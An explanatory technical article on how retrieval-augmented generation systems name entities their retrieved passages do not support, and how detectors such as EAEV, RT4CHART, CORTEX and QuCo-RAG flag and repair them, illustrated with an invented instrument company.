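# Detecting names that retrieved evidence does not support in AI answers, and repairing them by searching again

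## What it means for an answer to name something its evidence does not support

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search system has just fetched. Search assistants and company knowledge tools work this way. The fetched text reduces invented content but does not eliminate it, and what remains is hard to spot. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that an answer may contain a date or figure that is not in the document, and that nothing in the writing distinguishes it from the rest.

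Entities are the specific people, organisations, places, works and products that an answer names. For checking purposes, dates and quantities count too. Each occurrence of an entity is a mention. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that factual errors in RAG answers show up mainly in entities, which are also what readers most want to verify. Researchers usually call the whole problem hallucination, but that word covers both false and unsupported statements, which need different treatment.

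### How a name gets in without evidence

Before the system takes questions, someone splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, a retriever scores the passages by shared words (the standard method is BM25) or by how close their numerical representations of meaning are to the question's, and returns the few that score highest. The system adds these passages to the prompt alongside the question, usually where the user can't see them. The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the weights it learned in training.

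In that last step, the passages only make some continuations more likely, so the model can still produce names that do not occur in them. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which is to produce a plausible continuation rather than a true one, so the most probable continuation is fluent and confident-looking even where the model lacks the answer.

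An unsupported name can arise in several ways, which all look the same in the finished sentence. The model may write the name from memory because a company appeared in its training data, perhaps with a chief executive who has since left. It may misread the prompt and write a different name even though the right fact is there, which Jia and colleagues give as a reason for checking each entity separately. Or the passages may cover most of the question and the model fills the gap.

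### Five cases from one invented company

Take a made-up maker of weather instruments and the question "Who founded Tarnbrook Instruments, and where, and who runs the company that owns it now?" The search returns three passages:

- Passage A: "Edith Farrow founded Tarnbrook Instruments in Leeds in 1987. Colin Ashby was her first engineer."
- Passage B: "Osmund Holdings plc bought Tarnbrook in 2019."
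- Passage C: "Airports in thirty countries use Tarnbrook's rain gauges."

Some facts about this invented world are not in the prompt. Osmund Holdings trades as the Osmund Group. Its chief executive is Priya Raman, and a page in the collection gives her name, but the search did not return that page. Contrary to passage A, Farrow started the firm in Bradford. No Martin Hale has ever worked at either company.

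| What the model might write | What the passages hold | Supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Martin Hale runs the parent company." | No such name | No | No |
| "The Osmund Group owns Tarnbrook." | The same owner, under its registered name | Yes | Yes |
| "Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook." | The name, attached to a different fact | No | No |
| "Priya Raman runs the parent company." | No such name | No | Yes |
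| "Farrow founded the firm in Leeds." | The same statement, which is mistaken | Yes | No |

A program that only looks up each name in the passages would flag Hale, Raman and the Osmund Group. A flag is a checker's verdict that a mention or claim lacks support. The Osmund flag is a false alarm, since the evidence does support the sentence. The program would also miss Ashby, because his name appears in passage A. A mention should therefore count as supported when the retrieved text states the fact in which the answer uses the name, not whenever the name is present.

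The text that supports a claim may be spread over several places. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about a software free trial, which includes the claim that verified new users can get a one-time extension of seven days. One sentence of the source restricts the extension to the trial plan, another restricts eligibility to new users with verified identities, and a third gives the seven days. A check of the whole text finds support for the claim, but a check of two neighbouring sentences at a time does not.

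### Supported and correct

Martin Hale is invented and Priya Raman is the right answer, but the passages are identical in both cases and contain neither name. A checker that receives only the question, the answer and the passages therefore has no information to tell which name is correct. If Osmund's board replaced Raman with someone named Martin Hale, the correct answer would change but the checker's input would not. The checker can judge whether the passages support an answer, but not whether the answer is correct, so even a perfect checker would miss the mistake about Leeds.

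Jia and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat when they write of determining factual accuracy by aligning the answer with retrieved evidence, though they list incomplete retrieval among the limits of their method. Yu and colleagues are stricter, treating the retrieved text as the sole authority and accepting that some true statements will then count as unfaithful. They do so for a practical reason. Whether a subscription includes priority email support, for example, depends on the plan and changes over time, so the answer should come from the current policy document rather than from what the model learned in training. Anyone can then check a verdict by reading the retrieved passages.

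A study has to score each claim twice to judge both whether the evidence supports it and whether it is true. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) does this in its benchmark of questions about places. It splits each answer into the smallest statements that someone could check independently, then records whether each came from the supplied brief or from outside it and, separately, whether it is true. An outside claim counts as recall if it is true, as Raman would, and as hallucination if it is false, as Hale would.

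Deleting every unsupported name would remove the incorrect name, Hale, but also the correct one, Raman. A repairer can tell which kind of name an answer contains only with further evidence, which is the reason to search again.

### Hops and bridge entities

The search probably missed the page about Raman because the question never mentions Osmund. Finding who runs Tarnbrook's owner takes two steps, or hops. The first finds the owner, and the second finds who runs it. Osmund Holdings is the bridge entity, the thing found at one hop and needed to search for the next. A system that searches once, using the words of the question, will tend to return only pages about Tarnbrook. A mistake at one hop can also affect the next. If the model names the wrong owner, a search for that company's chief executive may well succeed and return solid evidence about the wrong person.

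### Where the checks came from, and how researchers score them

Researchers checked names in machine-written summaries against their sources before RAG existed. Each summary was based on a single article, so a program could compare the names in both and flag as suspect any that appeared only in the summary. RAG, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaced the single article with search results. With RAG, a name may also lack support because the system failed to retrieve evidence that exists. Summarisation is still used to test models, and the company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that ranks them by how faithfully they summarise a private set of articles.

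RAGTruth is the main dataset for studying whether RAG answers are supported by their evidence. It contains about 18,000 model-written answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data, in which human annotators marked words that the source didn't support or that conflicted with it. The models that wrote these texts are now old. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of faulty answers in the question-answering part ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

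Three other datasets supply questions that need several hops, each with a reference answer:

- HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia articles and marks the sentences that support each answer.
- 2WikiMultihopQA combines Wikipedia text with facts from the linked database Wikidata.
- MuSiQue chains single-fact questions into ones of two to four hops.

Their usual score is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to the reference after simple normalisation such as lower-casing. EM measures only correctness. "Priya Raman" gets full marks even with no evidence behind it, and "Osmund Group" gets zero if the reference answer is "Osmund Holdings plc".

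Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a detector works. Mulakkayala and colleagues ran a detector on 2,700 RAGTruth responses. It flagged 916, and annotators had marked 740 of those as faulty. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was therefore 740/916, or 80.8%. It missed another 203 faulty responses, so its recall, the share of faulty responses it caught, was 740/943, or 78.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

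All of these measures depend on the detector's threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random faulty item above a random sound one, with 0.5 as chance. A detector can have a good AUROC and still have poor precision. The verifier in the same study, a model that checks whether the source supports a single claim, reached an AUROC of 0.881. At its working threshold it caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of its flags were right, because it also flagged about 27% of the sound claims, which outnumbered the unsupported ones by nearly five to one.

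Some of those apparent false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. Yu and colleagues re-annotated its evaluation split and found about 1.7 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. An earlier re-annotation of 408 responses raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Precision measured against the original labels is therefore probably too low, and the size of the error for a given detector can't be known without redoing the labels.

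### How often models add unsupported content

Even a system that makes few unsupported claims can include one in many of its answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) scored eight systems on questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and about a civil code in French. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate of unsupported or contradicted claims, at 1.5%, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. The answers averaged 17.9 claims, so if errors fell independently at that rate, about 24% of answers would contain one (1 − 0.985^17.9). The worst system, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had a faulty claim in 48.3% of its GDPR answers. The study also tries to separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones, but that breakdown is hard to use because in several places the rate for contradicted claims alone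 is higher than the rate for both kinds together.

Those figures cover ordinary questions. Models do worse when the passages lack the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 39 models each question twice, once with a sufficient passage and once with the key information edited out, and counted how often a model answered in the second condition when it should have declined. Gemma-4-31B did so 23% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 28%. Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate to 57%, and to 79% on multi-hop questions, but cut Qwen3.5-9B's from 32% to 17%. Some of these answers were correct even though the passage did not support them, which the paper calls internal knowledge leakage.

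A small November pilot makes the problem look much more tractable. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases in which reference material covered some or all parts of a three-part question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when Mohammadi added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer only from the material and to admit what the material did not cover.

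That is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B still answered 49% of the time without sufficient evidence, since they also expect models to follow an instruction to keep strictly to the context. The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different kinds of gap. Mohammadi's missing parts rest on separate knowledge, so a whole topic is absent, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed as little as possible in a passage that otherwise fits the question. The second situation seems closer to what happens when a search engine finds the right company but the wrong page.

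In the pilot, models given the added instruction rarely brought in new facts, but they still overstated the ones they had. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5. A lookup would not catch this, because the figure is in the source. The measured rate of added claims depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, 2% of Haiku's covered parts carried an added claim, but with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same responses, the rate was 17%.

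None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But a model that is more accurate overall can still be worse at grounding its answers in supplied documents. On Google's benchmark of factual accuracy, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall (68.8 to 62.1) but lower on grounding (69.0 to 74.2).

### The procedure in order

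Suppose the model writes that Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook and that Martin Hale runs its owner, the Osmund Group. Checking and repairing that answer goes as follows.

1. List the names in the answer and match each to the passages, allowing for aliases, so that "Osmund Group" finds "Osmund Holdings plc". Hale matches nothing.
2. For each name that does match, check that the passage attaches it to the same fact. Ashby fails here.
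3. Decide what each flag calls for. Passage A already holds the correction for Ashby, while Hale needs evidence that the system does not have.
4. Write a new query for the one missing fact and keep the doubtful name out of it: "Osmund Holdings chief executive", not "Martin Hale Osmund".
5. Judge whether the new passages settle the fact. Search again if they do not and another attempt looks worthwhile; otherwise stop.
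6. Change only the affected words. Farrow replaces Ashby and Raman replaces Hale, or, if the search found nothing, the answer admits that the evidence does not name the chief executive.
7. Check the repaired answer again, because a rewrite can bring in a new unsupported name.

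## Finding the names in an answer and matching them to the passages

Checking starts with a list of every name, date and quantity in the answer. The list also needs each item's position, because a later repair may have to replace exactly those words.

### Extracting the mentions

Most systems build the list with some mix of taggers, patterns and language models. A named-entity tagger is a small model trained to label stretches of text as people, organisations, places and so on. It is fast, but it tends to miss kinds of name that its training data lacked, such as part numbers or local statutes. Hand-written patterns find dates, percentages and sums of money. A language model handles unusual names better, but it needs an extra call and may change the form of a name while copying it. If it lists "Osmund Group plc" where the answer has "the Osmund Group", a program that searches the answer for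 the listed name will not find the words it needs to change.

*Re:CAP* (2026), a tool for auditing what a RAG system's searches have covered, avoids that problem by requiring each name to be copied exactly from the source text, including spelling and capitals. A plain string search can then confirm every item. Its prompt tells the model to skip words too general to be useful in a search, such as "country", and to list names from the question separately from names that appear only in the answer. The second list deserves most of the checking. In the Tarnbrook example, it contains "Osmund Group" and "Martin Hale", which the model added to the user's "Tarnbrook". It also includes bridge entities.

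Jia and colleagues also collect noun phrases, so their list would include "first engineer" as well as "Colin Ashby". Checking noun phrases catches more errors but also gives the matcher more chances to raise a false alarm.

The program then puts the answer and the passages into a common form. Lower-casing, removing punctuation and dropping "the" are enough for most names. Numbers and dates need their own rules. Passage C has "thirty countries", so an answer with "30 countries" fails a plain lookup until a rule converts "thirty" to "30". Each rule also erases some distinction. Lower-casing, for example, makes the month "May" and the verb "may" identical.

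### Aliases and pronouns

Normalising can't match "Osmund Group" to "Osmund Holdings plc", so the checker needs a list of aliases or a looser way of comparing names. Public databases such as Wikidata hold alternative names for well-known entities, and a company can keep its own list for its clients and products.

Looser comparison of names is difficult. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) tested several methods of finding a place's entry in GeoNames, a public gazetteer, from an alternative name for the place. Matching whole words ranked the right entry first 1.6% of the time, and comparing short runs of letters, called character n-grams, did so 10.6% of the time. An off-the-shelf embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, reached 4.2%, and training it for the task raised that to 11.7%. A checker should do far better, because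 it compares each name with a few passages instead of a whole gazetteer. But the results are a reason for caution about off-the-shelf embedding models, a common first choice for this job, because the one tested did worse than character n-grams.

Pronouns make names harder to match in both the answer and the passages. Jia and colleagues link each pronoun in the answer to the most recent name. This takes little computation and is often right, but in "Edith Farrow hired Colin Ashby. She had started the firm in 1987", it links "She" to Ashby instead of Farrow and so credits him with founding the firm.

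The name may be missing from the passages altogether. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026), which describes a search system built on Wikipedia text, notes that an article usually names its people and places once and then refers to them indirectly. The page about Osmund might contain the sentence "The group's chief executive since 2021 is Priya Raman", but if the indexer cuts the page into passages, the passage with that sentence may not mention Osmund. BITEM therefore stores the article title and section headings with every passage, and counts a name as belonging to a passage if it appears in the title, the headings or the passage itself. The system does this to improve search, but a checker that reads the stored title and headings benefits in the same way.

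### Three ways to match a name

Exact containment, the plain lookup that wrongly rejects "Osmund Group", is easy to explain to a user. But a careless version also accepts "7 days" because those characters occur inside "17 days". Requiring whole words fixes that error, but the lookup still misses aliases.

Token overlap scores a name by the fraction of its words that appear in the passage, and accepts the name if the score is above a threshold. "Osmund Group" shares one of its two words with passage B, so it scores 0.5. "Bank of England" shares two of its three words with a passage about the Bank of Ireland, so it scores 0.67. Any threshold low enough to match Osmund Group correctly would therefore also match the Bank of England to the Bank of Ireland.

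An overlap check should count rare words, such as names and numbers, rather than every word. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) ran a search agent eight times on each question and scored each attempt by the share of its answer's words that appeared in its best-matching document. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones by 0.145 on tokens with digits and 0.092 on capitalised names, but by only 0.010 on common words, so a score that counts every word mostly measures noise. They judged correctness against a reference answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether the documents support an answer. The gap also remained when they shuffled the documents among attempts at the same question, which suggests that the score partly measures whether an answer fits the topic's documents in general.

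Embedding similarity compares the two lists of numbers by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. It can match "the parent company's boss" with "Osmund's chief executive", which refer to the same person. But Leeds and Bradford are both cities in West Yorkshire and appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings are likely to be close too, and an answer that swaps one for the other may pass the check.

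### Similarity scores on real errors

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that averaged three scores: how far the answer's embedding lay from the nearest document, how weakly the documents entailed the answer's sentences according to a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and how many of the answer's words had no similar word in the documents. For each dataset, Sinha set the detector's threshold to catch about 95% of the faulty answers, then counted the sound answers it also flagged.

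The detector flagged no sound answers when tested on artificial errors, which were made by giving a question the answer to a different one. On HaluEval, a collection of errors that ChatGPT wrote, it flagged all of the sound answers. This is because faulty and sound answers scored almost the same on HaluEval, averaging 0.33 and 0.30, compared with 0.49 and 0.11 on the artificial set. Even with the target loosened to catching 80% of faulty answers, the detector flagged 90% of the sound ones. Each of its three scores failed about as badly when used alone, and a larger commercial embedding model did no better. A combination of two entailment models improved on this but was still unusable, flagging 57% of the sound answers.

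GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the same kind of answers, flagged only 7% of the sound ones. It also caught only 67% of the faulty ones, so part of its advantage over embeddings comes from flagging less. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of sound answers if they too caught only 67% of faulty ones, so most of the gap remains.

The results on the other two datasets are weaker evidence. The detector flagged 88% of sound RAGTruth answers, but that dataset's incomplete labels may account for some of those flags. It also flagged 50% of the sound texts in WikiBio, a set of GPT-3 biographies, but there were only roughly 19 of them, because about 92% of the 238 texts were faulty.

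Sinha also scored whole answers or sentences, where one wrong name barely changes the average meaning. Scoring one name at a time avoids that dilution but doesn't solve the problem of Leeds and Bradford. It probably makes sense to use embeddings to find the passages worth reading, and a stricter method to decide whether they support the name.

### Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification

Jia and colleagues combine all three kinds of match in a method called Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification (EAEV), which they published in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. For each mention, the program uses keyword search and embeddings to find up to five short windows of text in the passages, and picks the most relevant as the primary evidence. It then computes three scores:

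- Identity is 1 if the mention contains the evidence or the evidence contains the mention. Otherwise it is a fuzzy measure of shared words between 0 and 1.
- Semantic alignment is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
- Consistency is the number of figures that the two texts share, divided by the number of different figures in either. If the mention is "1987" and the window holds both 1987 and 2019, consistency is 1/2.

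A weighted sum gives the support for the mention. The default weights depend on its type:

| Type of mention | Identity | Semantic | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Number or date | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Noun phrase | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The consistency term also earns a bonus when the evidence contains key words from the question. Separately, a set of simple patterns looks for outright contradictions, such as mismatched dates, and sets a conflict indicator to 1 if it finds any. The margin is then

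margin = support − β × conflict

with β = 1 by default, so a single conflict cancels even perfect support.

A name can match a passage by accident, so the program recomputes support after changing the text in four ways. It removes the strongest evidence window, removes punctuation and capitals, compresses spaces, or keeps only letters and digits. It uses the lowest resulting support as the measure of stability. The last three changes check whether the match depends on formatting. Removing the strongest window checks whether the name has support elsewhere, so it penalises a fact that the passages state clearly but only once.

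If the answer mentions an entity several times, the program averages the two best support scores, keeps the worst conflict and keeps the lowest stability. The final formula is

risk = σ(−margin) × (1 − σ(lowest support))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

#### A worked example

Suppose an answer names Edith Farrow twice as the founder of Tarnbrook. This example uses invented inputs and leaves out the bonus. Both mentions match exactly, so identity is 1, and their semantic scores are 0.80 and 0.60. Support is 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.81 for the first mention and 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.72 for the second, so the average is 0.765. Nothing conflicts, so the margin is also 0.765. If a second passage repeats the fact, support might never fall below 0.60 when the program disturbs the text. The risk is then σ(−0.765) × (1 − σ(0.60)) = 0.318 × 0.354, or about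 0.11.

The name Martin Hale appears in no passage. It has an identity score of 0.10 from chance resemblance and a semantic score of 0.30, so its support is 0.18. If the lowest support is 0.10, the risk is 0.455 × 0.475, or about 0.22. The table shows some variations.

| Name and situation | Support | Conflict | Lowest support | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrow, backed by two passages | 0.765 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
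| Farrow, backed by one passage | 0.765 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ashby, wrongly named as founder | 0.81 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Hale, in no passage | 0.18 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Hale, where a passage names someone else | 0.18 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Ashby gets a slightly safer score than Farrow does with one passage, because his name is in the evidence. Unless one of the contradiction patterns matches, flagging his name takes a different kind of check, such as an entity co-occurrence test. Priya Raman would get the same score as Hale.

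The risk score is also not a probability. It can only range from about 0.07 to 0.37 when support is between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag no entities.

#### The detector that the authors tested

Jia and colleagues used the formula's scores to prepare training data, tagging each entity whose margin fell below a cut-off. They then fine-tuned a language model to copy out an answer and add the tags itself, with extra weight on the riskier words. The published results come from testing this fine-tuned model, so they show that the scores make useful training labels, but do not show how well the formula would work if used directly.

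The authors searched for the best cut-off between −0.5 and −0.1, which is an odd range. Support by their definition is never negative, so a margin can fall that low only if the conflict indicator is 1. Read literally, the training data would then mark names that clash with the evidence but not names like Hale that merely lack evidence, unless a separate cut-off on stability catches those. The training prompt instructs the model to mark both.

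They compared the fine-tuned detector with eleven others on RAGTruth, HotpotQA and DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals. The best competitor was TSV, which works on a model's internal representations. The fine-tuned detector's average AUROC, where 100 is perfect, was 84.72 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 82.43 for TSV; 79.63 against 77.04 with LLaMA2-7B; and 87.55 against 84.21 with LLaMA2-13B. These gains are steady but modest, and TSV was marginally ahead in one of the nine comparisons.

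These figures are for whole answers, which is the bigger issue for repair because a detector that tags the wrong name in a faulty answer still gets full credit. On RAGTruth, AUROC for individual entities was 77 to 78 for all three models, compared with 82 to 88 for whole answers. The paper gives no competitor's score for individual entities.

The models are also old, with LLaMA2 dating from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. EAEV again came out ahead in a supplementary test on the newer Qwen3-8B, with an F1 of 75.4 against 72.4 for the best competitor. But its precision and recall in that test were 87.5 and 81.6, and an ordinary F1 can't be lower than both, so the reported F1 must come from some other way of averaging the scores.

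Removing the stability test from the LLaMA2-13B version lowered average AUROC by 5.5 points. Removing consistency lowered it by 4.0, semantic alignment by 3.5 and identity by 2.4. Of these reduced versions, only the one without identity still beat TSV. So embedding similarity does seem to help when combined with other measures, though it was nearly useless alone in Sinha's tests.

The method is also sensitive to how much of the answer around each mention the program compares with the evidence. Shrinking that window from 30 tokens to 20 lowered the score by 6.5 points, and widening it to 40 lowered it by 4.9. Both drops are larger than EAEV's lead over TSV.

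EAEV does not repair answers, which the paper lists as a limitation, and its showcase example suggests what might go wrong if a repair system relied on its tags. The passages give the height of the mountain Masherbrum as 7,821 metres and that of Khunyang Chhish as 7,823. The answer gives both heights correctly but calls Masherbrum the taller. The detector tagged both "Masherbrum" and "7821 m", even though that height matches the passage. A repair system that acted on the second tag would search for a replacement for a correct figure.

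The unused formula might be more useful for repair than the fine-tuned model, because it records the window compared with each name and whether the result was a conflict or just a lack of support, while the model returns only tags.

### Detectors that mark stretches of text

Many detectors mark any span, or stretch of the answer, that looks unsupported, without first listing the names. *LettuceDetect* (2025), a widely used example, reads the passages, question and answer together, gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported, and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. It can catch errors that involve no name, such as "verification is not required".

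However, a span rarely corresponds to one name. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counted 13,277 marked spans in RAGTruth. Their median length was five tokens, only 10.5% were a single token, and almost half were longer than five. A flag on "in Leeds in 1987" does not show whether the place, the year or both lack support, so a repairer still has to extract the names inside the span and match each one to the passages.

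Accuracy at this level is low. *RAGTruth* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reported an F1 of 52.7% for its own fine-tuned detector, which did worse on subtle errors than on evident ones. Still, using the detector to pick whichever of two responses had fewer flagged spans cut the share of faulty responses from 9.8% to 5.6%.

Yu and colleagues later tested LettuceDetect against their more complete labels. Measured by character count, 72.7% of the text it marked was faulty, but it marked only 29.4% of the faulty text. On RAGTruth++, the smaller re-annotated set of 408 responses, 91.2% of the marked text was faulty, but it marked only 13.5% of the faulty text. A repair system could mostly rely on the marked text being faulty, but it would leave most of the errors in place.

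The paper's own system, RT4CHART, instead finds more of the faulty text but also wrongly marks more text. It splits the answer into claims, has a language model check each claim against the passages, and maps the verdicts back to the text. On the larger set, it found 58.6% of the faulty text, but only 39.9% of the text it marked was faulty, probably because it often marks whole sentences.

Unlike LettuceDetect, RT4CHART gives a repairer the evidence behind each verdict. For a contradicted claim, it returns the sentences that refute it, which often contain the correct name. This evidence is only moderately accurate. For contradictions that RT4CHART correctly detected, annotators had also marked about half of the returned text as refuting the claim, and the returned text included 59% of what they had marked.

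Few detectors point to evidence, partly because the training data is not labeled for this. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that RAGTruth does not link the faulty words to the relevant words in the source. Yu and colleagues have since added such links, but only for contradictions.

Some newer detectors write out their reasoning before they mark anything. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RLSeek*, found that these detectors' mistakes tend to occur when their reasoning never quotes the documents. So they trained their own detector to quote a relevant piece of the source at each step, which improved detection on RAGTruth and on a second dataset of news summaries. A repairer could reuse those quotations.

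*SOPO* (October 2026) uses the scoring rule as the training signal. The model's reward is its span F1, or 1 if it marks nothing in an answer that has no errors. Marking anything in an error-free answer gives an F1 of zero, so even a single false alarm there gets the lowest possible reward.

### Reading the model's internal state

The internal signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. This signal works poorly once passages are in the prompt. Kook and colleagues found that their agent gave systematically higher probabilities to words that also appeared in the retrieved documents, whether or not those words were correct. They call this copy inflation. A model that copies Colin Ashby's name from passage A may therefore give it a high probability even if the name is wrong.

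Detectors that use a model's internal activations have more information. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a finished answer through an open model twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference should be larger for words that depend on the passages. Some words depend on an earlier sentence of the answer instead, so the method also estimates how much of the difference came through that sentence and subtracts it. A small classifier then scores each token.

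With Qwen3-8B as the reading model, CORTEX reached a token-level AUROC of 0.937 on RAGTruth's questions, compared with 0.908 for the best competitor. The reading model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works on answers from closed commercial models.

Part of CORTEX's accuracy comes from a final smoothing step, which assumes that neighbouring tokens nearly always share a label. This assumption suits RAGTruth's long spans, but it could plausibly make CORTEX miss a single wrong name in an otherwise sound sentence.

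In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) build the detector into the generator and train the two together, again on labels for content that the retrieved text does not support. They report better detection and fewer unsupported statements in the model's answers.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, detect invented names while the model is still writing. Their probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and converts it into a probability. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens. The best version, which also adjusts some of the model's weights, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. With the threshold set to flag 10% of sound entities, the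 probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

These labels measure whether a web search backs an entity, not whether the passages support it. Claude 4 Sonnet looked up each entity, and those the search did not back were counted as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. By that standard, Martin Hale would count as hallucinated and Priya Raman would not. Unlike a passage check, the probe has some chance of telling them apart, because it draws on what the model learned in training. But it does not target answers that contradict the supplied documents, and according to the paper, it can miss false relations between real entities, as in Ashby's case.

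Probes also do poorly on wrong names that a model draws from a strong but misleading association, as in "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared these errors with errors that have no such association behind them. With LLaMA-3-8B, existing detectors had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on the first kind, in some cases no better than chance, and 0.86 to 0.93 on the second. The researchers conclude that internal states show mainly whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

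Association errors, which probes tend to miss, were more common for popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, they made up 1% of responses and other errors made up 94%. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were association errors. Naming a former chief executive who is closely associated with a company in the training data would probably be an error of this kind, though neither team tested outdated facts in a RAG system.

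A probe can show which parts of an answer need repair and perhaps which name to look up first. It doesn't provide a passage, a replacement or a reason for the flag, so the system still has to match the name against the evidence. Probing and evidence matching seem complementary, but little work combines them. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, leaves combining probes with retrieval to future work.

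## Names that appear in the evidence but belong to another fact

A name lookup accepts "Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook", although Ashby was only the firm's first engineer. This is a wrong-relation error, in which the answer misstates how two related names are connected. In a wrong-subject error, the answer attaches a real fact about one thing to another, for example by presenting a rival company's sales figures as Tarnbrook's.

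To catch these errors, a checker has to test whether the evidence supports the connection between the names, as well as whether the names appear in it. It can check whether two names occur near each other, check whether the evidence links them by the same relation as the answer, or have a model read the passages and judge the whole claim.

### Checking names in pairs

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, check pairs of names while the model is still writing. Their system does the following for each new sentence:

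1. A small language model turns the sentence into triplets of head, relation and tail. "Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook" becomes (Colin Ashby, founded, Tarnbrook).
2. For each triplet, the program counts the windows of text, by default 1,000 tokens long, that contain both the head and the tail. The relation plays no part in the count.
3. If any triplet has a count of zero, the system flags the sentence, searches for the head and relation, and writes the sentence again.

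The windows come from the OLMo-2 models' 4 trillion tokens of training text, not from the retrieved passages. A count of zero therefore suggests that the two names never appeared together in that text and that the model had little basis for linking them.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It correctly names the director, Xawery Żuławski, but then invents a mother called Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occur together in the corpus, so the system searches again and finds the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

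Min and colleagues leave the relation out because its wording varies more than names do. One text might have "employed by" where another has "worked at". But without the relation, a positive count proves little. Company histories might mention Ashby and Tarnbrook together hundreds of times without calling Ashby the founder. The count also ignores order, so "Tarnbrook bought Osmund Holdings" scores the same as "Osmund Holdings bought Tarnbrook".

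### The errors that the pair test misses

Min and colleagues sampled 200 of OLMo-2-7B's wrong answers on each of two multi-hop datasets to see which hallucinations the pair test missed. They used GPT-5.2-Thinking to mark the hallucinated sentences, then checked which ones the test had flagged.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Caught by the pair test | 95 (51.9%) | 95 (47.0%) |
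| Missed | 88 (48.1%) | 107 (53.0%) |
| Wrong relations among the missed | 60 (68.2%) | 63 (58.9%) |
| Caught after adding a relation check | 149 (81.4%) | 156 (77.2%) |

Wrong relations that the pair test missed made up nearly a third of all hallucinated sentences. The test probably catches more than half of errors in general, though, because the sample contains only questions that the system got wrong, which leaves out errors that the test caught and a new search then fixed.

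The relation check applies when the two names occur together. It joins the head, relation and tail into one phrase, such as "Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook", and looks for that phrase in the corpus. If the phrase never occurs, the system searches again. This raised exact match by 2.4 points on HotpotQA and 2.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

It also raised the number of searches by 39% on HotpotQA and 51% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Per 1,000 questions on HotpotQA, it ran about 1,040 extra searches and got 24 more correct answers, or roughly 43 searches for each additional correct answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it ran about 1,250 extra searches and got 21 more, or roughly 60 for each.

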